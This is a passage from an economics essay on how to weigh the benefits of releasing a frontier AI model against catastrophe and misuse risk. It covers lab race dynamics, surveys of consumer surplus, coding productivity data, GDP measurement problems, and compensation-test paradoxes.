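Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds the prize for being first. Three labs gain from arriving early, but each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least:

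3 × 0.25% + 7.5% = 8.25%

The 0.25% is the monthly discount rate, and the 7.5% reflects the better odds of winning the prize. If one rule bound all three labs, moving faster would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning, and the threshold would be 0.25%. The labs would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If the chance of catastrophe when the labs race is 25% rather than 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

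Gan set the strength of competition to make labs race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that competition is this strong. The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out gains to customers and losses to everyone else. The model still shows why a lab could agree that slower development would be better for all labs but refuse to slow down alone.

### From a technology to one release

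A planner's judgment of advanced AI as a whole does not determine whether a developer should release a particular model. For the technology in Jones's paper, the cut-off is 35% with log utility and 4.9% with a γ of 2. For a release that permanently raises consumption by 1%, the simple formula gives 0.17% and 0.16%, respectively. The curvature of utility hardly matters for such a small change, because consumption stays almost the same. The cut-off is roughly the percentage gain divided by *v*, or 1% ÷ 6.

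A technology can therefore pass while one of its releases fails. Suppose AI would raise consumption by 50% and carry a 3% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the cut-off is 5.3%, so the technology passes. A single release that raised consumption by 1% and carried a 0.5% chance of extinction would fail, because its risk would be three times its cut-off.

Most releases also provide only a temporary benefit, since a better model soon replaces them, while extinction is permanent. In the invented release, $55bn of net gains over one year comes to about $7 for each person alive. At Jones's value of $250,000 per year of life and a 2% discount rate, a person's future is worth about $12.5m. The break-even chance of extinction is then about 1 in 1.8 million, close to the 1 in 1.5 million that a $10m VSL gives.

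The curvature of utility matters again over a long series of releases. Suppose each release raises consumption by 1% and adds a 0.15% chance of extinction. Planners with γ = 2 and with log utility would both approve the first nine releases, but the planner with γ = 2 would then stop, while the one with log utility would approve 63 in total.

The effect of one developer's decision also depends on how its rivals respond. If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. That is still a large benefit, but withholding a single AI model while continuing to develop the next one would probably achieve much less, because the danger in Gan's model comes from how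 fast labs advance, whether or not they release each AI model.

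## How are the economic benefits of a release measured?

The $60bn gain to users in the hypothetical release was an assumption. An analyst can estimate such a figure from the developer's revenue, the time users save, the extra work they produce, their consumer surplus or the change in GDP. These measures overlap, so adding them would count some gains twice.

Suppose a freelance translator who values an hour at $30 pays $20 a month for a model and finishes the same work in 90 hours instead of 100. The developer's revenue is $20, the time saved is worth $300, and the translator's surplus is the remaining $280. Output per hour rises by 11%. If the translator takes the ten hours off, GDP doesn't change, because the translator's extra $20 in business costs offsets the developer's extra $20 in sales. If the translator fills the ten hours with other work at $30 an hour, GDP rises by $300. The translator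 is $280 better off either way, and adding the extra GDP to the value of the time saved would count the same hours twice.

Revenue is the easiest of these to observe, but it misses most users because they don't pay. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025, against an estimated 400 million weekly users. Revenue is also a payment from users to the developer, so only the developer's profit should be added to users' surplus. That profit may be small compared with users' gains. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3% of the gains from major technologies in the late twentieth century. At that ratio, if users gained $60bn, the developer's profit would be less than $2bn.

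Time savings are a closer measure of what users gain. Coyle and Poquiz consider them a core way that AI produces benefits, but note that surveys of how people spend their time are infrequent and lack detail. An hour saved on one task is worth less than an hour's pay if the worker spends part of it correcting the model's mistakes or waiting for a colleague.

### More code than software

Programming offers the best evidence on how much of the time saved reaches the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect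 of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Activity as a multiple of activity without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that agents working alone cannot release software, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases. The gap is slightly narrower when the comparison includes only the other two kinds of tool, which raised commits by 140%.

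Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who still have to review code, test it and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with two equally important inputs, both starting at 1, shows what this implies:

output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × review<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

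If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

A new app benefits no one until people use it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data also exclude software that firms write for themselves, which could account for much of the value. Still, valuing the extra code at what programmers used to charge for it would overstate the benefit.

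Broader evidence is mixed. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised code output by 3.6%. Executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reported little effect on productivity over the previous three years but expected sizable gains. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas sees signs of such gains in national data that statisticians revised sharply upwards in March 2026. If Imas is right, AI as a whole is raising productivity, but national data cannot show which model was responsible.

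### What people would accept to give AI up

Economists can also ask users directly how much a service is worth to them. In an online choice experiment, they offer people money to give up the service and observe who refuses. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis developed this method in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018) for free services such as social media, which have no price from which to estimate demand.

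For generative AI, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve. The area under the curve is the average willingness to accept (WTA):

average WTA = sum, over every dollar from $0 to $500, of the share of users who would refuse that amount

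| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average WTA per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116bn | $172bn |

The last row is the average multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. Analysts should not subtract subscription fees from it, because people who give up a tool also stop paying for it, and presumably allow for this in their answers. The newest figure, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183bn for July 2026. Between March and July, the number of users grew and the average valuation fell slightly.

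A small group of users accounts for much of the total. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, that 12% contributes about $60 of the $124.50 monthly average. If they would have demanded $2,000 each, the yearly total would be about $420bn. If half of them place no value on AI and refused because they disliked the question, the total would be about $131bn. The 12% figure also rests on few responses. If equal numbers of respondents saw each of the seven offers, only about 270 saw the $500 offer, and about 33 refused it.

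The same research team has published different figures for similar dates. In March 2025, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) put the consumer benefit for 2024 at about $50bn. By August, Collis and Brynjolfsson put it at $97bn, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Brynjolfsson's *GDP-B* (2025), presented in May 2025, gave a preliminary median value of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, while the July survey found about $3 for all AI tools together. The surveys support the conclusion that users gain far more than they pay, since estimated worldwide consumer revenue was only $14.2bn in 2025, but they do not establish the size of the gain to within a factor of two.

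A common objection is that nobody in the AI surveys had to act on their answer. In earlier experiments on Facebook, participants had a 1-in-50 chance that researchers would hold them to their answer, and about 400 people deactivated their accounts and received the money. Brynjolfsson reports that people valued Facebook more highly when the stakes were real than when they were hypothetical, so hypothetical answers do not always exaggerate. Whether the same is true of AI is unknown, and it would be hard to check that someone had stopped using every AI tool for a month.

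WTA is the right measure for deciding whether to withdraw a model that people already use. For a model they don't yet have, the compensation test uses willingness to pay (WTP), which is usually lower. *PRISM-X* (2026) measures WTP by having participants try four AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers choose one assistant at random, and anyone whose bid at least covers the cost of providing it can subscribe at that cost. Participants do best to bid exactly what a subscription is worth to them, whatever the cost turns out to be. If it is worth $8 to someone, a bid of $4 would miss a subscription they would want at $5, and a bid of $12 could make them overpay by $2 if the cost is $10. Because people bid on each assistant separately, an analyst can compare a new model with the one it would replace.

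### GDP and GDP-B

GDP is a poor measure of AI's economic benefits because it adds up production, and most AI output goes into producing something else. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the United States spent $219bn on AI computing in 2025. It also estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% that year, because the price of a given level of performance falls by about 94% a year. The blog Conversable Economist points out that the value to users did not necessarily grow by 2,000%, since extra speed and power may be worth less and less to them. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain.

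Coyle and Poquiz list several gains that national accounts miss or record badly. Firms use AI bundled with search engines and office software, so no separate purchase appears. Statisticians often value public services by what they cost, so a school or hospital that does better work on the same budget shows no extra output. Measured output can fall as people become better off, for example if a chatbot gives accurate medical advice that used to require a paid visit. Free services add something to GDP through advertising revenue, as City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* notes, but advertisers' spending doesn't measure what users gain. Harm can also raise GDP. If criminals use a model to break into a company's network, the company's spending on repairs may count as output. When prices change as fast as they do in AI, real GDP also depends on which year's prices statisticians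 use.

GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, is an attempt to include free and new goods. Brynjolfsson starts from a consumer's total income, *T*:

*T* = *p* × *q* + *w* × *z*

Here *p* and *q* are the prices and quantities of goods people buy, *z* is the quantity of free goods, and *w* is the value researchers assign to each unit of free goods, based on what people would accept to give it up. GDP-B growth is the rise in *T* after adjusting for inflation. If a person's market income stays at $50,000 and they gain a free service worth $500 a year to them, GDP growth is zero and GDP-B growth is 1%. Brynjolfsson calculates that counting Facebook in total income raises US growth between 2003 and 2017 from 1.83% to 1.87% a year. The $56bn rise in AI's consumer surplus between the two surveys is equivalent to about 0.2% of US GDP.

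To value a new good, economists treat it as if it had been on sale at its reservation price before its release. The reservation price is the lowest price at which a consumer would buy none of it. Someone with a reservation price of $50 a month for an AI assistant gains $30 a month when it launches at $20, as if its price had fallen from $50.

GDP-B can measure how much a country gains from AI, but substitutes make it hard to divide the total among products. A driver might demand $30 a month to give up all digital maps but only $2 to give up Google Maps while Apple Maps is still available. Brynjolfsson's team allows for such substitution within a category of digital goods but not between categories. The same difficulty arises in a release decision, because the model will usually have close rivals.

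### From the value of AI to the value of one release

Nearly all of the $183bn would still exist if a developer withheld its next model, because users would keep the previous model and could switch to a rival's. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, which suggests that these tools are close substitutes for the average user.

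*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) comes closest to measuring the added benefit of newer models. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Caoui used about 85,000 of these comparisons to estimate how much users value different models, then calculated how much better off they were with the models available in July 2025 than with those available in July 2024. Surplus per user rose by 38% if people choose the best model for each request, and by 54% if they stay with one company.

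To convert this to dollars, Caoui took $98 a month as the starting value in 2024, which gives a gain of $37 to $53 a month. But Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues date the $98 to July 2025, the end of the period. If they are right, the gain was $27 to $34 a month, or about $32bn to $41bn a year for all US users. That covers a year's improvements by all developers combined, so a single release provides only part of it. The estimate also assumes that votes on single answers reflect what people gain from months of use.

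Usage data suggest that some releases do more than replace existing models. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that releases differ greatly in whether they attract new users or take demand from competitors. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, developers switched to it from Sonnet 3.5, but use of rivals' models hardly fell, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro displaced little use of any existing model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that use of closed models kept rising after two major Chinese open-weight releases. But because the market is growing so fast, rivals can lose customers to a new model and still grow. New use is also worth less than it appears if people would otherwise have done the task by hand or with a search engine.

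In the invented release, the $60bn is the users' gain over having no such model. Suppose that without the release, the previous model and rivals' models would give the same users $40bn of benefits a year, and that a rival will launch an equally good model in six months. The release then adds $20bn a year for half a year, or $10bn.

The developer also expects to make $6bn of profit, but $5bn of it comes from customers who leave other AI companies. Those companies lose the $5bn, so only $1bn is a gain to society. If rivals also cut their prices, their customers gain what the rivals lose, and the total changes only if lower prices lead people to use AI more. The damage from misuse, like the benefits, should be compared with what would happen without the release. If criminals could do $4bn of the $5bn of damage with other models, the release adds $1bn of damage.

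| | Compared with having no such model | Compared with what users would otherwise have |
|---|---|---|
| Users' gain | +$60bn | +$10bn |
| Profit, all developers together | not counted | +$1bn |
| Misuse losses | −$5bn | −$1bn |
| Total before catastrophe risk | +$55bn | +$10bn |
| Break-even chance of catastrophe | 5.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the release adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe to the danger from models already available, its net value is now zero instead of +$45bn.

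A delay costs less than withholding the model. If the developer waits three months and the rival keeps to its schedule, users lose half of the six-month lead, which costs $5bn after adjusting for profit and misuse. Counting a quarter of the full $60bn instead would put the loss to users alone at $15bn. The delay is worthwhile if the developer can use it to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000. The delay costs more if it also holds up the developer's later models, because users then wait longer for those too.

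The benefit of releasing a model depends as much on how long it stays ahead of its rivals as on how good it is. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find that the leading models change often and that the price of a given level of capability has fallen about a thousandfold. Withholding any one model may therefore lose little, even if the total benefits of AI are large. The loss could be large if every developer withheld its models, or if the withheld model could do something valuable that no rival would soon match.

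### Medical research and cyber defence

Some of the largest benefits may go to people who never use the model. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues leave changes in the pace of scientific discovery out of their estimate, and patients cannot say how much money they would accept to give up a drug that does not exist yet. An analyst can still value medical research the same way as catastrophe risk, by applying a VSL to each expected life saved.

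Suppose a model has a 10% chance of bringing forward by six months a treatment that will save 20,000 lives a year. The expected benefit is 1,000 lives saved, worth $10bn at $10m per life, the same as the users' gain in the example above. It would also offset a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Anyone who counts that catastrophe has no good reason to exclude the earlier treatment as too speculative, since it is 1,000 times as likely.

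The benefit needs the same scrutiny as the harm, however. If discovering a drug takes two years and testing and approval take eight, a model that halves the discovery stage makes the drug available after nine years instead of ten. If another developer's model would make the same discovery four months later, the release prevents only four months' worth of deaths. If researchers can use the model under restricted access, the medical benefit is not a reason to release it to everyone.

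The value of cyber defence is the damage it prevents. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious software flaws, and attackers would have exploited 2% of them at a cost of $20m each. Fixing all of them would prevent $400m of damage. If companies fix only 80%, they prevent $320m. If other tools would have found half of those flaws just as soon, the benefit of the release is $160m.

Much of the value of using a model to find security flaws goes to patients of a hospital that stays open or customers whose data stays private. They do not know that a model protected them, so a survey of its users would not capture their gain. GDP would not count it either, because a prevented attack leaves no transaction to record. To estimate this gain, analysts need to know how quickly companies fix the flaws and which flaws attackers were likely to find.

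## What if a release changes the prices used to value it?

Suppose a city plans a bridge that would save drivers a million hours a year. An analyst can multiply those hours by what an hour is worth today, then subtract the cost of steel and labour at today's prices. The UK government's Green Book notes that forecasts of costs and benefits usually rest on assumptions about quantities and prices. Those assumptions are fairly safe for a bridge because it uses a tiny share of the world's steel and hardly affects what anyone earns, so prices will be nearly the same after it opens.

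A non-marginal change is one large enough to alter the prices and incomes that analysts use to value it. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, point out that a marginal project must leave both relative prices and the economy's growth rate roughly unchanged. They study what goes wrong when growth changes. With log utility, the usual method overstates a one-off gain by approximately:

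overstatement = ½ × gain ÷ consumption

The method overstates gains because it doesn't account for extra dollars being worth less to people who have become richer. A gain worth 1% of consumption comes out 0.5% too high, which hardly matters, but a gain worth 10% comes out about 5% too high.

The errors can be much larger for projects that last decades, since the analyst bases discount rates on a growth forecast that the project itself would change. For a plan to stabilise carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, Dietz and Hepburn found an error of $25 trillion in one case, about 30% of the plan's true value. In another case, the usual method gave the plan a negative value under two of three growth forecasts, although the plan raised welfare. They also found that, for a hydroelectric dam in Laos that cost around 10% of national consumption to build, the usual method got the sign of the dam's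 value wrong for some values of the curvature of utility.

A single AI model looks small by this standard, since the $60bn gain in the invented release is about 0.05% of world output. But the same model might halve the price of translation, which would be a large change for translators and their customers. Dietz and Hepburn leave such price changes out of their analysis, so an analyst still has to check the markets a release affects most, even after checking that it is small for the whole economy.

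### One change at two sets of prices

In this invented example, AI makes cognitive services such as tutoring and legal advice much cheaper, and one person buys six times as many of them. But their income falls, human care becomes more expensive, and they buy half as much care as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive services | 5 units at $10 | 30 units at $1 |
| Human care | 10 units at $10 | 5 units at $12 |
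| Total spending | $150 | $90 |

At the old prices, the 25 extra cognitive services are worth $250 and the 5 lost units of care are worth $50, so the change is worth +$200. At the new prices, the services are worth $25 and the care is worth $60, so the change is worth −$35. If 100 million people had the same change, the total would be +$20bn at the old prices or −$3.5bn at the new ones.

An index number turns such a comparison into a ratio. In these formulas, *p* is a price, *q* is a quantity, 0 means before and 1 means after:

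Laspeyres index = Σ*p*<sub>0</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> ÷ Σ*p*<sub>0</sub>*q*<sub>0</sub> = $350 ÷ $150 = 2.33

Paasche index = Σ*p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> ÷ Σ*p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>0</sub> = $90 ÷ $125 = 0.72

Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = √(2.33 × 0.72) ≈ 1.30

The Laspeyres index uses old prices, so it counts the thirtieth cognitive service at $10, although the person buys it only because it now costs $1. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives an extreme case in which someone turns the oceans into orange juice. At the old price of juice, the economy would appear to have grown explosively, but people would just have free orange juice.

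The Paasche index uses new prices and has the opposite fault. It counts the sixth cognitive service at $1, although the person might have paid nearly $10 for it. The LessWrong post *What do GDP growth curves really mean* describes the same effect in GDP figures calculated at recent prices, where goods that have become very cheap count for almost nothing, however much they once mattered.

Here the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes differ more than threefold and fall on opposite sides of 1, so the sign of the change depends on which prices are used. Someone who saw only their geometric mean, the Fisher index of 1.30, would not know this and might see a 30% improvement. The Fisher index would also be 1.30 if the Laspeyres index were 1.31 and the Paasche index 1.29, in which case the choice of prices would hardly matter.

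We can't tell from the person's purchases whether they are better off. They could not have afforded the later purchases before, and they cannot afford the earlier ones now, so they never chose between the two. Suppose a unit of care is always worth $10 to them. People buy a service until one more unit is worth only its price, so the first extra cognitive service is worth about $10 and the last is worth a twelfth of a unit of care, or $0.83. The person is better off if the 25 extra services are worth more than the $50 of lost care, or more than $2 each on average. They gain $75 if the average is $5 and lose $12.50 if it is $1.50, but they would buy the same quantities in both cases.

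An analysis of the AI market alone would show consumer surplus rising by $157.50, if demand for cognitive services follows a straight line between the two points. That figure leaves out the $60 fall in income and the higher price of care. Surveys that ask how much money people would accept to give up AI have the same limitation, because respondents answer based on their current incomes and current prices.

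The quantities may be wrong too. AI systems often improve a great deal without a change in price, and Coyle and Poquiz say this makes it hard for statisticians to separate price changes from quality changes. Suppose the 30 units are really 15 sessions with a model that has become twice as good. If statisticians count only the sessions, they will measure the gain at old prices as $50 instead of $200.

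The gap is widest for new goods, because they have no old price. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), as quoted in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich and died in 1836 of an infection that about $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. He would presumably have paid a fortune for them, so the same treatment is worth a fortune when valued at the most he would have paid and about $10 when valued at today's price.

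### Growth that depends on the route

Statisticians try to avoid choosing between distant sets of prices by chaining. They measure growth over each short period using that period's spending, then link the periods together:

growth in one period = sum, over all goods, of share of spending × growth in quantity

If a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to real consumption. Real GDP works in a similar way.

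Trammell explains that chaining gives consistent results for arbitrary changes in technology only if people's tastes are identical and homothetic. With homothetic tastes, someone with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. Real people don't, since the rich spend a smaller share of their money on basic food. As a result, growth in one good changes how much weight the others get, and total growth depends on the order in which the changes happen.

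Suppose the person in the two-good example values an extra cognitive service at (5 ÷ quantity)<sup>1.387</sup> units of care, which fits their purchases both before and after the release. They end up slightly better off, by the equivalent of about 1.5 units of care.

| Order of changes | Change in chained real consumption |
|---|---|
| Cognitive services expand, then care shrinks | −4% |
| Care shrinks, then cognitive services expand | +40% |

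Both rows have the same starting point, end point and personal tastes. When cognitive services expand first, they become so cheap that care takes 80% of spending, so the later loss of care gets a heavy weight. When care shrinks first, its share of spending starts at only 67%, so its loss gets less weight. An economy could follow the second route to the end point and the first route back, ending with the same goods it started with but 46% more measured consumption.

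The number of goods matters as well as the order. In Trammell and Jones's example, people consume only food, whose output grows by 5% a year, until someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People soon have so much food that more of it is worth little to them, and they spend a rising share of their money on music. Real GDP growth falls to 3% when quartets take half of spending, and eventually approaches 1%. Without quartets, growth would have stayed at 5% forever, so real GDP would end up arbitrarily higher even though people would be worse off.

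Trammell adds that if the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls again. People then have the same food as they would have had if nobody had invented quartets, but their real GDP is lower.

In another of Trammell's examples, each new good grows more slowly than those before it: 5% a year for food, 2.5% for quartets, 1.67% for haircuts, and so on. In the long run, a world with *n* goods grows by (5/*n*)% a year. A world with ten goods grows at 0.5%, compared with 5% for a world with one, although people would be much better off with ten. Trammell acknowledges that this may seem rigged, but gives two reasons why more variety could slow measured growth in practice. Researchers have to divide their effort among more goods. New goods also start out expensive, so firms make few of them and are slower to learn how to make them cheaply.

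A model that only makes existing services cheaper could therefore add more to real GDP than one that also helps people invent valuable new services, but that would be a bad reason to prefer the first model.

### The record of GDP so far

The Cato Institute's *GDP Good Actually* calls GDP an imperfect measure but one of the most reliable indicators of human well-being. In *Beyond GDP*, Jones and Klenow (2010) combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a single index of welfare and found that it was highly correlated with GDP per person, though the exceptions were often large. By their index, living standards in Western Europe were much closer to American ones than GDP suggests, and those in many African and Latin American countries were further behind.

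Trammell accepts that people are usually better off in richer countries, during booms, and in later centuries. But all three patterns would also hold in the world where each new good grows more slowly. Its richer countries would have more of every good available at the time, and its people would gain as inventions accumulated. Using GDP to decide whether to invent the next good would still lead to the wrong decision.

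A release decision is a choice of that kind, between a future with the model and a future without it. History provides no data on the futures people did not choose. Trammell's examples prove that one such future can have higher GDP but lower welfare than another. They don't show how often this happens, and Trammell does not try to assign probabilities to different paths of technology.

For a release that slightly improves existing services, the past correlation still seems a good reason to treat higher GDP as good news. That reason is much weaker for a release that transforms what people can buy. Trammell's central 50% range for the peak growth rate if AI automated everything runs from about 10 times to a trillion times today's rate. Much of that range reflects uncertainty about which goods people would want once today's goods were abundant.

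### Approving a release and then its withdrawal

The Kaldor-Hicks test needs no index because it depends only on whether the winners could compensate the losers. But in 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the test.

In this invented example, a release leaves society with one more cognitive service but one less unit of care, perhaps because carers move to other jobs. Ann gets 2 points of well-being from a cognitive service and 1 from a unit of care, while Ben gets 1 from the service and 2 from the care.

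| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 cognitive service, 1 care: 3 points | 1 cognitive service: 2 points |
| Ben | 1 care: 2 points | 1 cognitive service, 1 care: 3 points |

Ben gains from the release and Ann loses. Ben could give Ann three-quarters of a cognitive service, which would leave Ann with 3.5 points and Ben with 2.25. Both would be better off than without the model, so the release passes the test. Ben doesn't compensate Ann, because the test does not require it.

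A regulator then considers withdrawing the model, which would restore the first column. Ann would gain and Ben would lose, but Ann could give Ben three-quarters of a unit of care, leaving Ann with 2.25 points and Ben with 3.5. Both would be better off than with the model, so the withdrawal passes too.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Under that rule, neither the release nor the withdrawal would qualify, and the regulator would need another way to decide. The contradiction disappears if Ben actually compensates Ann, because no division of the original goods could then make both of them better off.

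### When the variations add up to the wrong total

In practice, analysts apply the test by adding up everyone's compensating variation (CV). Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a positive total does not guarantee that the winners could compensate the losers.

Suppose Cara and Dev share 100 cognitive services and 100 units of care. Cara always spends three-quarters of her income on cognitive services, and Dev always spends three-quarters of his on care. A policy raises Cara's share of their total income from 25% to 75% without producing more of either good. Since Cara prefers cognitive services, their price rises from $0.60 to $1.67, while care stays at $1.

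| | Before | After | CV | Equivalent variation (EV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 50 cognitive, 10 care | 90 cognitive, 50 care | +$114 | +$53 |
| Dev | 50 cognitive, 90 care | 10 cognitive, 50 care | −$88 | −$68 |
| Total | 100 of each | 100 of each | +$26 | −$15 |

The policy creates $26 of value by the usual rule. But the original division was already efficient, so nobody could gain without someone else losing. Cara would have to give up her entire gain to make Dev as well off as before. The $26 appears because CV measures compensation at the new prices, which would change back if Cara paid it. EV uses the old prices and is wrong in the other direction.

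As the change gets smaller, the error shrinks much faster. If Cara's share of income rose only from 25% to 30%, the CVs would add up to about $0.17. Boadway's result is therefore little reason to distrust the total for a minor release. It matters more for a release that moves a lot of income between groups with different needs, because part of a positive total could come from the redistribution alone.

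### People who lose income lose weight in the total

AI can lower some people's wages while raising the value of other people's shares. This changes how much each of them can pay for what they want, even if they want it as much as before.

Suppose a translator and a shareholder in an AI company each have an income of $50,000. They disagree about whether to restrict a developer's next model, and each would give up 1% of their income to get their way. Each has a willingness to pay (WTP) of $500, so the two amounts cancel out. Now suppose that, before the decision is made, an earlier model cuts the translator's income to $25,000 and raises the shareholder's to $75,000. If both would still give up 1%, the translator's WTP is now $250 and the shareholder's is $750. The total now favours the shareholder by $500, although both care about the decision as much as before.

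The cost-benefit analysis of the earlier model includes the translator's lost $25,000, which the shareholder's gain offsets. But every later decision that uses current incomes will give the translator less weight.

The same thing happens to the price of risk. Trammell and Jones express the value of a statistical life (VSL) as:

VSL = well-being over the rest of a person's life ÷ well-being from one extra dollar

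Losing income makes an extra dollar more valuable to a person, so their VSL falls even if they value their life nearly as much as before. Trammell and Jones cite reviews that put the income elasticity of VSL between 0.7 and 1.5. Halving someone's income would then cut a $10m VSL to between $3.5m and $6.2m.

If a release halved the incomes of a million people and also gave each of them a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, it would cause 100 expected deaths. Those deaths would be valued at $1bn using people's value of a statistical life (VSL) from before the release, but at only $350m to $620m using their VSL afterwards. The harm would look smaller only because the release had made people poorer. Using incomes from before the release avoids this for one decision, but the next release would then be valued using the lower incomes. A social welfare function can give more weight to a poorer person's dollar.

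### What a dollar is worth in a bad outcome

The value of a dollar also depends on what happens to the person who receives it. In the main case in *Hedging the Singularity*, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to a typical household. The household's consumption therefore falls by 25%. If γ is the household's risk aversion, the value of one more dollar, compared with a dollar today, is:

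(consumption afterwards ÷ consumption today)<sup>−γ</sup>

The model sets γ at 4, so an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much as today (0.75<sup>−4</sup>). An analyst who used only average consumption would conclude that it was worth a fifth as much (1.5<sup>−4</sup>). The answers differ by a factor of 16 because average consumption doesn't show who received the gains.

The result depends heavily on γ. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives plausible estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and adopts 1.0. Across that range, the household's extra dollar would be worth only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it is today.

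Suppose a release gives a household that consumes $50,000 a year a 95% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 5% chance of losing a quarter of its consumption, or $12,500. The average gain is $325. After adjusting for how much each dollar matters to the household, the same gamble is worth about +$220 if γ is 1 and −$230 if γ is 4.

Share prices can mislead for the same reason. Households in the model buy AI shares partly as insurance, because the shares pay more in the outcome where households lose income. With a 1% yearly chance of that outcome and no extinction risk, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a release adds $100bn to a developer's market value, part of the rise may reflect investors' fear of displacement. An analyst should not count that part as a benefit.

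### A $1bn limit that changes meaning

Ordinary inflation makes a fixed limit, such as the $1bn of property damage in California's law, stricter over time. At 3% a year, $1bn will buy in ten years what $744m buys now, so smaller disasters will reach the limit.

Changes in relative prices are harder to correct for. Suppose three disasters each cost exactly $1bn to repair at the old prices in the two-good example, with hands-on human work costing the same as care:

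| Work needed for repairs | Cost at old prices | Cost at new prices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million cognitive services | $1bn | $100m |
| 50 million of each | $1bn | $650m |
| 100 million units of human work | $1bn | $1.2bn |

The same physical damage to a hospital could count as a catastrophe if people had to rebuild by hand, but fall far below the limit if AI could rewrite the lost software cheaply. The lower figure may be reasonable if repairs have become easy, but it is less so if the victims suffer just as much while they wait, because the repair bill never included their suffering. Rising asset prices have the opposite effect. If the price of AI chips doubles, a fire that destroys the same chips does twice as much damage in dollars.

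Legislators could adjust the limit for inflation, but they would have to choose a price index. In the two-good example, an index weighted by the old quantities falls by 17%, which would turn a $1bn limit into $833m. An index weighted by the new quantities falls by 74%, which would turn the same limit into $257m. California's 50-person test needs no such adjustment.

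## What if a release changes what people want?

Suppose a developer plans to release an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to like a friend. Before the release, each of 100 million future users would pay at most $5 for a year of access. A year later, each would demand $100 to go without it for another year. The yearly benefit is $0.5bn at the first figure and $10bn at the second. If the companion also does $2bn of harm a year, the benefit must exceed $20 per user to pass a cost-benefit test, so the release fails at $5 and passes at $100.

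The compensation test uses willingness to pay (WTP) before a release and willingness to accept (WTA) afterwards. Under this test, a regulator should block the companion's release, because users would gain only $0.5bn. But if the developer releases it anyway, the regulator should not withdraw it a year later, because users would then lose $10bn. Neither the release nor the withdrawal passes the test, so a developer gains by launching first and leaving the analysis until later. Scitovsky's example had the opposite problem, since both passed.

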